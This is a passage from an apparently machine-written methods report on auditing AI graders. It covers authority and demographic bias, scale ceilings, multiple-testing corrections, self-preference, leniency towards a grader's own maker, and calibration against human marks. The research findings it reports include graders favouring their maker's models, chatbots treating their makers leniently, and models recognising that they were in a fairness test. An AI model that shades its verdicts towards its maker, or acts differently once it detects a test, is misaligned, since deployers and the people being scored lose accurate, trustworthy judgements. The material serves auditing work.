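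Some auditors skip the pairs and use statistics to subtract the effect of length or formatting from scores they already have. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) warns that this can damage a good grader's scores. If careful writers use more headings, subtracting the effect of headings also removes some of the credit for care.

### Cited authority

To test for authority bias, the auditor adds a reference to an answer that gives it no real support. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a wrong answer about decimals cites an impressive-sounding textbook. Such citations turned 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but only 5.6% of o4-mini's and 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The figure was 62.5% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to grade. These models are now old, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a specialised grader is safer.

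The cue needs to appear beside good answers as well as bad ones. Zhao and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of programs and added cues to the prompts, including an appeal to authority that favoured one program. Several cues raised accuracy when they favoured the correct program and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. An auditor who averaged the two cases could miss a strong bias.

### The writer's identity

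Tests of demographic bias borrow the matched job application method. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models identical job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases under names that suggested different races and genders. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a Qwen3.5 model. They rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four.

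Across 40,726 requests, Vohra and Ravikiran found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. The closest result to an effect in hiring was a 0.047-point rating advantage for Black applicants on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). A charitable-aid benchmark had earlier reported an advantage of 0.090.

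A null result like this means little unless the test can detect a real gap. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but for a gap of 0.10 the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could easily have missed a bias that small. An auditor of any grader can run the same check by changing a known share of the recorded verdicts and repeating the analysis.

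When the four candidates had the same application, the models tied them every time, and when Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the request was for, 89% of the free answers named a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had the models rank candidates of varying quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and position. Only 2% of free answers then mentioned a fairness test. In these rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

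One of their side tests nearly produced a false finding. With reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had been assigned different applications in that part of the study. On the applications that both groups shared, the effect of the rewording was −0.01. The same error can occur in a smaller audit when the grader returns a malformed reply to one version of a pair and the auditor keeps the other version.

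Zhou and colleagues tested identity more directly by adding a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. After the addition, 10% to 13% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 19% to 26% of o4-mini's became wrong. The other answer had no added sentence, so the graders may have been penalising an irrelevant remark rather than the identity it stated. A fairer design would add a statement of the same form to both answers and vary only the group.

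Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their results for names may not hold for dialect. A dialect test of the refund company's grader would need its own pairs. The auditor could have speakers of the dialect rewrite the customer's messages, leaving the agent's replies unchanged. Other speakers would then check that both versions sound natural and make the same request.

### Scores near the end of a scale

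A numerical scale can make one feature's effect seem to depend on another when it doesn't. Suppose headings and a citation each add one point to an essay's score on a scale from 1 to 5. An essay that starts at 2 gets 3 with either feature and 4 with both. An essay that starts at 4 gets 5 with either feature and 5 with both, because 5 is the maximum. An auditor who tests only strong essays would conclude that a citation helps plain essays but not formatted ones.

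Statisticians call this pattern, in which one feature's effect depends on another, an interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reproduced the problem with artificial data. The underlying effects simply added up, but once the scores were rounded to the answer scale, the test found interactions more often than its nominal 5% false-alarm rate in 19 of 20 settings. The interactions exist in the printed scores, but they come from the scale's limits and the rounding.

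The same limits can shrink or reverse a paired difference. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, used two graders on the same replies. One gave the control conversations an average of 0.289, while the other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207. That higher average left less room for the test conversations to score higher, and the difference changed sign for two Claude models. Both graders still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order.

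*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that AI graders' scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale and tie frequently. The simplest precaution is to choose texts that score near the middle in the pilot and to report how many scores fall at each end.

If many scores still reach the limit, the auditor can use a Tobit model, which treats a 5 as "5 or higher" and estimates the effect on an underlying scale without a ceiling. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey of people's attitudes, compared this model with ordinary regression. On a question where under 1% of answers were at the top of the scale, the two estimates were almost the same, 0.13 and 0.12. In a second study, the treatment raised the share of answers at the top by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. Because the model relies on assumptions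 about the unobserved part of the scale, choosing texts that rarely score at the limit is better than correcting for the limit afterward.

### Reversing the scale

If the rubric defines the scale, a grader should give the same judgement whether "excellent" is a 5 or a 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven graders on five public sets of answers in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* Each grader scored every item with the normal rubric, then with the numbers reversed, then with the normal rubric again. On a five-point scale, subtracting a reversed score from 6 makes it comparable with a normal one.

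To allow for noise, Kim and colleagues took the agreement between the two normal runs and subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed runs. On a set of 1,600 summaries, three of the graders scored as follows:

| Grader | Normal and repeat agree | Normal and reversed agree | Loss from reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
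| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally robust if the auditor checks only the reversed scores, but Gemma's loss is four times as large as GPT-5.4's. Of the 35 combinations of grader and test set, 34 showed some loss and 30 lost more than 2 points.

The loss doesn't prove that the normal scores are wrong. Rubrics in which 1 is the best score are unusual, and a grader might handle them less well. Kim and colleagues checked this in one case by also running the reversed rubric twice. GPT-4o-mini's two runs agreed slightly less often under that rubric, but allowing for this reduced the loss only from 25.2 to 23.4 points. The number still seems to influence the verdict, apart from its meaning in the rubric.

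Averaging the normal and reversed scores helps somewhat. On test sets with known correct choices, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases and lowered it in two. Many of the gains were small, and the method doubles the cost.

### Testing many features at once

An auditor who tests enough features will find an apparent bias by chance. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real bias, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 84%.

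The Holm method controls the chance of making even one false claim. The auditor sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect, from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the auditor compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and claims an effect for each test until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on, and the auditor claims an effect for every test up to the last one that passes.

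The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods give different results on Soumik's 20 tests of ways to reduce bias. Five tests had p-values below 0.05: two below 0.0001, then 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.011. Holm keeps three, because the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.004, is above its limit of 0.0029. Soumik reports two in one passage, but these p-values give three. Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all five. An auditor who plans to accuse a provider of a specific bias has good reason to use Holm, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for features to investigate further.

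Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of pairs needed. If the refund company's auditor tests ten features and wants each to pass the strictest Holm limit of 0.005, the audit needs about 2,510 pairs per feature instead of 1,480. It may be better to choose three features that could plausibly harm someone and write them down before collecting any data.

### Biases that survive rewording

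*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows that sample verdicts in a deployer's prompt can bias a grader. The graders in the study accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, the measured accuracy of the same answers rose by 26.8 points on one test set and 15.6 on another. Using mostly rejections had no comparable effect. Balancing the samples removed the inflation, so a deployer can fix this problem without changing models.

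The auditor can separate a prompt's effect from the model's by repeating the test under several wordings, but three are too few. If rewording moved the paired difference up or down at random, all three results would have the same sign a quarter of the time. With six wordings, that would happen about 3% of the time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also found that three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate of how much phrasing matters.

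The new wordings should differ by more than a few synonyms. The auditor could reverse the scale, reorder the criteria or replace the numeric score with a pass or fail, as long as the standard for a good answer stays the same. If a gap appears only under the refund company's own prompt, the auditor should tell the company before telling the provider.

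## Testing whether a grader favours its own maker

Some biases would benefit the provider. Suppose the refund company uses its provider's grader to choose between agents built on that provider's model and agents built on a rival's. The provider would gain or lose business depending on the result. Public benchmarks have the same conflict of interest. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a test of models on financial documents, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a grader and also ranked it. OpenAI's models are the most popular graders for medical benchmarks, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). A grader may also have to mark text about its maker, such as a summary of a lawsuit.

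### Three kinds of favouritism

A grader may prefer text that it or a closely related model wrote. Familiarity is one possible cause, because a model can predict text like its own more easily. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that graders gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens from unrelated models. Adjusting for this difference shrank the measured favouritism by 61%, although more predictable text may also be better. An auditor usually can't repeat this check on a closed grader, because interfaces that return log probabilities generally do so only for the model's own output. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studies the preference in hiring, where an applicant might gain an advantage by writing a résumé with the same model that screens it.

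A grader may also prefer models that were trained on its output. Developers often train new models on text from stronger ones, so a grader can favour another developer's model for producing text that resembles its own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes three forms of this "preference leakage": the grader and the model that supplied the training text can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or both can belong to the same family.

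Finally, a grader may treat its maker's conduct leniently, for example by passing a vague apology from its maker but failing the same apology from a competitor. This bias depends on what the text is about, so it can appear even in text written entirely by a person.

### Why a raw preference proves little

A grader may favour its maker's models because they are better. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other graders also placed those answers about second on average. Qwen3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of its competitors' answers, but this was still higher than the other graders placed them.

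The remedy is to compare how different graders rank the same answer. Ansari and colleagues took the average rank an answer got from the other seven graders and subtracted the rank it got from the model that wrote it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 positions. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Opus 5's bias was 0.97, but an answer that others already rank second can rise by only one position, so this measure can understate favouritism in graders whose own answers are strong.

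Scores need a further correction for severity, because a harsh grader can score its own answers low and still favour them over others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0 to 5 scale than other graders did, yet still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. In the refund company's case, suppose the provider's grader passes 95% of transcripts from the agent built on its maker's model and 90% of the rival's, while outside graders pass 93% and 92% of the same transcripts. Subtracting the outside graders' gap of 1 percentage point from the provider's gap of 5 leaves 4 percentage points that may be favouritism.

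The same error can distort head-to-head comparisons. Awuni and colleagues tested graders from four open model families, none of which marked its own text. The Qwen grader supported Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers, while the Yi grader supported Yi answers 0.4 points less. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's were the weakest. When they instead compared how much different graders supported the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points.

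### Matching answers on quality

Another remedy is to compare only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

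LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

The paper's results show no clear correlation between a model's bias and the quality of its own answers, although its introduction suggests that stronger models are often more biased. Thirteen models could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Six of them favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were in between. An auditor therefore can't assume that a capable grader is fair.

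The quality check is only partly independent, because it relies on two more graders. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts grouped a set of deliberately difficult answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. Google, which makes Gemini, also makes two of the tested models, both versions of Gemma.

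The baseline has a weakness too. As the paper defines it, each outside answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline should equal about half the rate at which the grader picks the same answer in both orders. This corrects for position bias but not for taste, so a grader that prefers lists and writes lists would still seem to favour itself. The results for separate types of task are even less reliable, since one model's text-generation bias is 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another. An auditor could improve the design by comparing answers that people marked similarly, or by using questions whose answers software can check.

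### Changing the name on the answer

Swapping author labels shows whether a grader reacts to the name or to the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then score one another's selections. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After adjusting for selection quality and grader severity, and excluding two graders that gave almost everything one of two scores, Chae and colleagues found a remaining self-preference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

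The favouritism returned when the prompt labelled the selections by source. The graders gave selections an average of about 4.9 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it credited another language model, whether or not the label was true.

Hiding the names is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough when the grader reads ordinary prose. Ansari and colleagues found their large bias when the graders saw no names. When they added the models' names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the medical graders responded to style or reasoning, which the story selections didn't contain.

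Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from graders made by several companies. An auditor who swaps company names should therefore send the same labelled answers to other companies' graders, and count a higher score as favouritism only to the extent that the name raises scores more with its own company's grader than with the others.

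### Testing for leakage

Leakage is hard to detect from outside because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Favouritism within a model family is a warning sign, but it has other explanations. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied graders that read both images and text, found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. Those models share a starting point, so they may write alike even if none of them learned from another's output.

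A cleaner test needs a model whose training is public. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on answers from R1. An auditor could have the Qwen model answer the same questions before and after that training, then have R1 and several unrelated graders score both sets of answers. The training probably improved the answers, and the unrelated graders' scores would reflect that. If R1's scores rose by more than theirs, leakage would be a plausible cause.

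### Leniency towards the maker

Finke and Casper (2026) ran a preregistered audit, *Corporate Loyalty*, of how models discuss bad news about AI companies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompts that asked, for example, whether the author was fair or whether the user should boycott the company. Other models scored how favourably each answer treated the company. The analysis adjusted for the average effect of each model, story, prompt and grader, so a model that was favourable to every company would not appear loyal to its maker.

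Models from four of the seven companies treated their makers more favourably. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no significant effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The effects look small partly because, to score 1, a model would have to praise its maker and condemn every other company every time.

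These models were writing answers, and they may behave differently as graders. Finke and Casper also tested whether the graders in their study scored answers differently when the story was about the grader's own maker, and found no significant effect for any company. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the graders rated how favourably an answer treated a company, not whether the company had behaved well.

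To test leniency directly, an auditor could write fictional incident reports that differ only in the company's name. The provider's grader and outside graders would score each report using a rubric that covers whether the company gave enough detail and offered a remedy. The reports need to be believable for every company named. In Finke and Casper's study, a keyword search found signs that Anthropic's models doubted the news story in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, but only 9% of those about other companies.

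### Comparing graders without a correct answer

People may reasonably disagree about how harshly to mark a company's apology. The framework in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2026) avoids the need for a correct answer by measuring how far one model departs from its peers. The auditor picks a suspect model, a group of models from other providers and a sensitive subject, then asks all the models the same questions.

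The framework measures departure in two ways. First, software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how far the suspect's answers lie from its peers'. Second, a grader scores each answer for evasion and slanted framing. For each question, the auditor subtracts the peers' median score from the suspect's, then takes the median of these differences across all questions.

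On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek's own service for its R1 model scored 6 or 7 points above its peers on a ten-point scale, depending on the grader. The same model on Amazon's servers did not stand out, and neither version did on sensitive US subjects. Meta's chatbot differed from its peers on questions about Meta, while the open version of Llama 4 did not. These results suggest that the differences came from how the companies had set up their own services.

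Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested models' answers, but their method can be adapted to graders by replacing the answers with verdicts. The auditor would calculate the difference between the grader's verdicts and those of its peers on texts about its maker, then subtract the same difference on matching texts about other companies to remove the effect of the grader's usual severity.

A grader can differ from other graders and still be right. In Soumik's formatting test, the comparative method would have flagged GPT-4o, the only one of the five graders without a strong preference for formatted answers. But people preferred formatted answers only slightly, so GPT-4o was probably the closest to human taste.

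Peers can also share a bias that the comparison will miss. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly nine models responded to five test prompts. Some Qwen and GPT models, which come from different companies, were as similar to each other as models from the same family. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that their peer models were mostly Western and that another group could give different results. They recommend treating each peer as the suspect in turn. On US subjects, this check showed that the distance measure wrongly flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, though the graders flagged neither.

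### When to bar a grader from scoring its maker's models

A deployer can usually rent another provider's grader, so barring one from this task requires weaker evidence than a public accusation would. A ban is reasonable if the grader favours its maker's answers more than outside graders do, by more than the noise floor, and the excess remains when names are hidden and prompts are reworded. The excess should also be large enough to change a decision. The refund company's excess of 4 points would qualify, since the outside graders found a difference of only 1 point between the agents. A grader that consistently marks its maker's models down is equally unsuitable.

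The auditor also needs human marks or checkable answers that support the outside graders before saying that the grader is wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by doctors, so their results don't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol's rankings are mistaken, but they do justify keeping it away from rankings that include its own medical answers. A ban should normally cover the maker's other models too, because Awuni and colleagues found favouritism between related models.

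### What a mixed panel can fix

A panel of graders from several providers reduces the effect of favouritism. If one grader in four moves its own answers up by 2.94 positions, their average position across the panel rises by about 0.74. Including every competing model on the panel doesn't cancel the bias, because some graders favour themselves more than others. With the biases that Ansari and colleagues measured, a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B would help Sol's answers by about half a position more than Opus 5's.

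The deployer could exclude each model's relatives from the panel that scores it, but then different models would face different graders, and the deployer would have to correct for some graders being harsher than others. Using only graders whose makers have no model in the contest is simpler, if good enough ones exist.

The financial benchmark also reported average scores from four graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.31, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.30, GPT-5.5 scored 4.09 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.15. All four graders ranked Llama last, and its average was well below the others, so that result is fairly secure. The order of the top three is uncertain because only 0.22 points separate them and Anthropic made both the top two models and two of the four graders.

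A mixed panel can't outvote a bias most of its members share, and adding a grader that resists the bias when working alone may not help. Wang and colleagues had one model review another's reasoning before giving a final answer. When the prompt claimed that most people favoured a wrong answer, Kimi-K2.5 answered correctly 87.5% of the time when working alone, but only 40% of the time after reading a Qwen model's reasoning. If panel members read one another's verdicts, the auditor should test the panel as a whole with controlled pairs.

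## Comparing the grader with human judgement

To measure how often a grader's verdicts are wrong, an auditor needs human labels, which are verdicts that people give on the same items under the same rules. Controlled pairs and comparisons with other graders can't measure this, so an auditor without human labels couldn't say, for example, that the refund company's grader misses a fifth of rule-breaking transcripts.

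*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that a grader's scores may replace human ones when little is at stake and the quality being measured is well defined. For judgements that involve values, such as those about safety or mental health, expert ratings remain the standard.

### Choosing and blinding the items

A simple random sample is often wasteful. If people labelled 500 of the company's 10,000 monthly transcripts, they would find about 15 that break the rules, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The auditor can instead sample the fails and passes separately and spend most of the budget on the passes, which nobody has read.

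Even then, misses are hard to count. A random 1,000 of the 9,500 passes would contain about six of the 60 misses. From those six, the auditor could conclude only that the total was probably between 20 and 120, so the grader might be catching anywhere from 66% to 92% of violations. To calculate overall rates, the auditor also has to weight the labels, because each pass in this sample represents 9.5 transcripts.

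People should label the transcripts without knowing the grader's verdict. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, compare this with clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment. They had six AI graders rate the same answers with and without other agents' comments. Seeing the comments changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different graders. People and the grader should therefore see the same material, or a difference in information may look like a difference in judgement. The company's existing reviews of failed transcripts are weak evidence because the reviewers knew that the grader had failed every one.

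The auditor can also include some items with known answers. Guerra and colleagues found that graders gave high ratings to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct, but to 97.5% when the graders could see the correct answer. A similar check on the human labellers would show whether they need more information or clearer rules.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the grader and a person give the same verdict. The refund company's grader reaches 96.8%, slightly less than one that passed everything. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, allows for this:

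kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The company's grader fails 5% of transcripts, and 3% break the rules. Random verdicts at those rates would agree on 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.3% of transcripts, which leaves 7.7 percentage points for a grader to gain over chance. The company's grader gains 4.5 of them, so its kappa is 0.045 / 0.077, or 0.58. A grader that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

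Kappa can be very low when nearly every item gets the same label. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers checked 200 actions. One marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They agreed on 95.5%, but they would have agreed on about 94.6% by chance, so kappa was only 0.173. The reviewers had interpreted "correct" differently for actions that were safer than the expected one.

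Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. In this report's examples, sensitivity is the share of rule-breaking items that the grader marks as failing, and specificity is the share of acceptable items that it marks as passing. The company's grader has a sensitivity of 240/300, or 0.80, and a specificity of 9,440/9,700, or 0.97. Some papers treat a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps the two terms, so an audit should define them.

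A grader's scores can be close to human scores even when it classifies many cases differently, so an audit needs to check both scores and classifications. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the human score, on a scale from 0 to 5, for 82% of drawings. It flagged 99% of the drawings that people had scored as impaired, but cleared only 28% of the rest. GPT-5 was more balanced, flagging 88% of the impaired drawings and clearing 81% of the rest. Models from all three companies tested also avoided the ends of the scale, which barely affects the average share of scores within one point.

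### How raw agreement flatters graders

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 graders and published the results in June 2026. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the graders' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 to chance, but chance can't explain most of it. They excluded items that people had called ties when they calculated raw agreement, while kappa covers all three labels. If the three labels were equally common, as they assume, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The reported kappa corresponds to agreement on only 65% of items. The graders probably did badly on the ties that were excluded from raw agreement.

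On RewardBench, a test with no ties, the average gap was about 10 points, roughly what the correction for chance would produce. An auditor who reports raw agreement should therefore say which items that figure covers.

Results on one test may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th out of 21 on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct. Agreement can also vary between criteria in the same rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three graders with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but the values for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

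### An audit of twelve essay graders

Correlation with human marks can hide a large difference in severity. If a grader takes 100 points off every essay, the correlation stays the same, but many more students may fail.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity and correlation for 12 graders on 2,377 student essays. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, marked out of 1,000, and 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. The graders were six Anthropic models, three from Amazon, two from Meta and one Qwen model, all accessed through Amazon's cloud platform. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except for one Anthropic model that became unavailable before the English essays. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli preregistered the main hypotheses.

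On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. All 12 graders' correlations with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama's was 0.50 and Sonnet's was 0.53, so a school comparing the two by correlation would see almost no difference.

On the English essays, the two trained human markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven AI graders' averages spread over 15% to 33%. Eleven graders will spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for this. The graders' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human markers'.

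The Portuguese human marks came from essay-correction websites that didn't record who gave them, so it's uncertain how far the graders are from a true human standard. That uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point spread between graders. Unreliable human marks also lower the correlations between the graders' marks and the human ones. On the English essays, the second person's marks correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set, and the best graders reached 0.51 to 0.69.

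The order of the graders by severity was also less stable in English. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order changed considerably in English but little in Portuguese.

### Five changes of version

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. In all five pairs, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would plausibly produce.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
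|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so an auditor can't predict the next change from the last one. Each comparison covers both the model and the software that runs it, and the audit can't separate their effects.

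A small monitor would catch most of these changes. Sunkavalli repeatedly drew 20 essays, compared the two versions' scores and ran a standard statistical test. For four of the five pairs, the test detected the change at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of runs. Detecting the 19-point Opus change required about 100 essays.

Two of the preregistered predictions failed. Sunkavalli had expected correcting for severity to change the ranking of graders by agreement with people. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, below the 0.107 threshold for ruling out chance. The test could have missed real effects smaller than that threshold.

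The other failed prediction was that updates would change severity without changing agreement. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. Someone who tracked only agreement would therefore have had some warning, but wouldn't have known whether the new grader was harsher or more lenient.

In the halo effect, one general impression influences the separate marks for, say, grammar and argument. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that graders might show more of this effect than trained people, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no grader showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human markers. Because this check came later, Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

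### What calibration repaired

To calibrate a grader, the auditor has people mark some "anchor" essays and adjusts the grader's scores by the average difference. Sunkavalli tested this after the preregistered work. The typical error on other Portuguese essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line instead of a constant reduced it to 154, though the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which neither method can remove. Averaging repeated scores made them steadier but didn't resolve this disagreement.

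Calibration had a larger effect at a pass mark of 600. Before calibration, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibrating with 100 anchor essays reduced that to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of students would still have got the wrong result.

When Sunkavalli calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, the false 133-point drop between them almost disappeared on average. A single calibration would typically still be off by about 7 points.

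A constant adjustment also works badly if the grader is harsher on good essays than on weak ones. On the Portuguese essays, the graders averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay can reach the top fifth through an unusually generous human mark, and a second marker would tend to score it lower. To reduce this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the graders with another's. The pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent from one and reversed in the other, so an auditor should test for it on the deployer's own material.

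### Correcting a failure rate

With pass/fail verdicts, the auditor can use the grader's error rates to estimate how many items are really bad. The observed failure rate has two parts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 fails 12% of transcripts. The corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Among 1,000 transcripts, about 93 would break the rules. The grader would fail about 75 of those and 45 of the other 907, for the observed total of 120.

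The auditor has only estimated the two error rates, and the result should reflect that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance. With O for the observed rate, T for the corrected rate, N for the number of graded items, and G and B for the numbers of good and bad items that people have labelled, it is:

[O(1 − O)/N + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/G + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/B] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

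With 10,000 graded transcripts and 100 labelled items of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. An auditor who treated the error rates as exact would report 8.5% to 10.2%, which is far too narrow. An adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples shifts the interval to about 2% to 14%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from specificity, because most transcripts are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Splitting the same 200 labels into 170 good transcripts and 30 bad ones would reduce the margin from 5.3 to 4.4 percentage points. If the bad transcripts all come from those the grader failed, its sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

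The correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the auditor divides by 0.10, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative rate. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 should mark at least 5% of items as failures, so an observed rate of 4% produces a negative result, which suggests that the specificity has changed or that the estimate of it was wrong.

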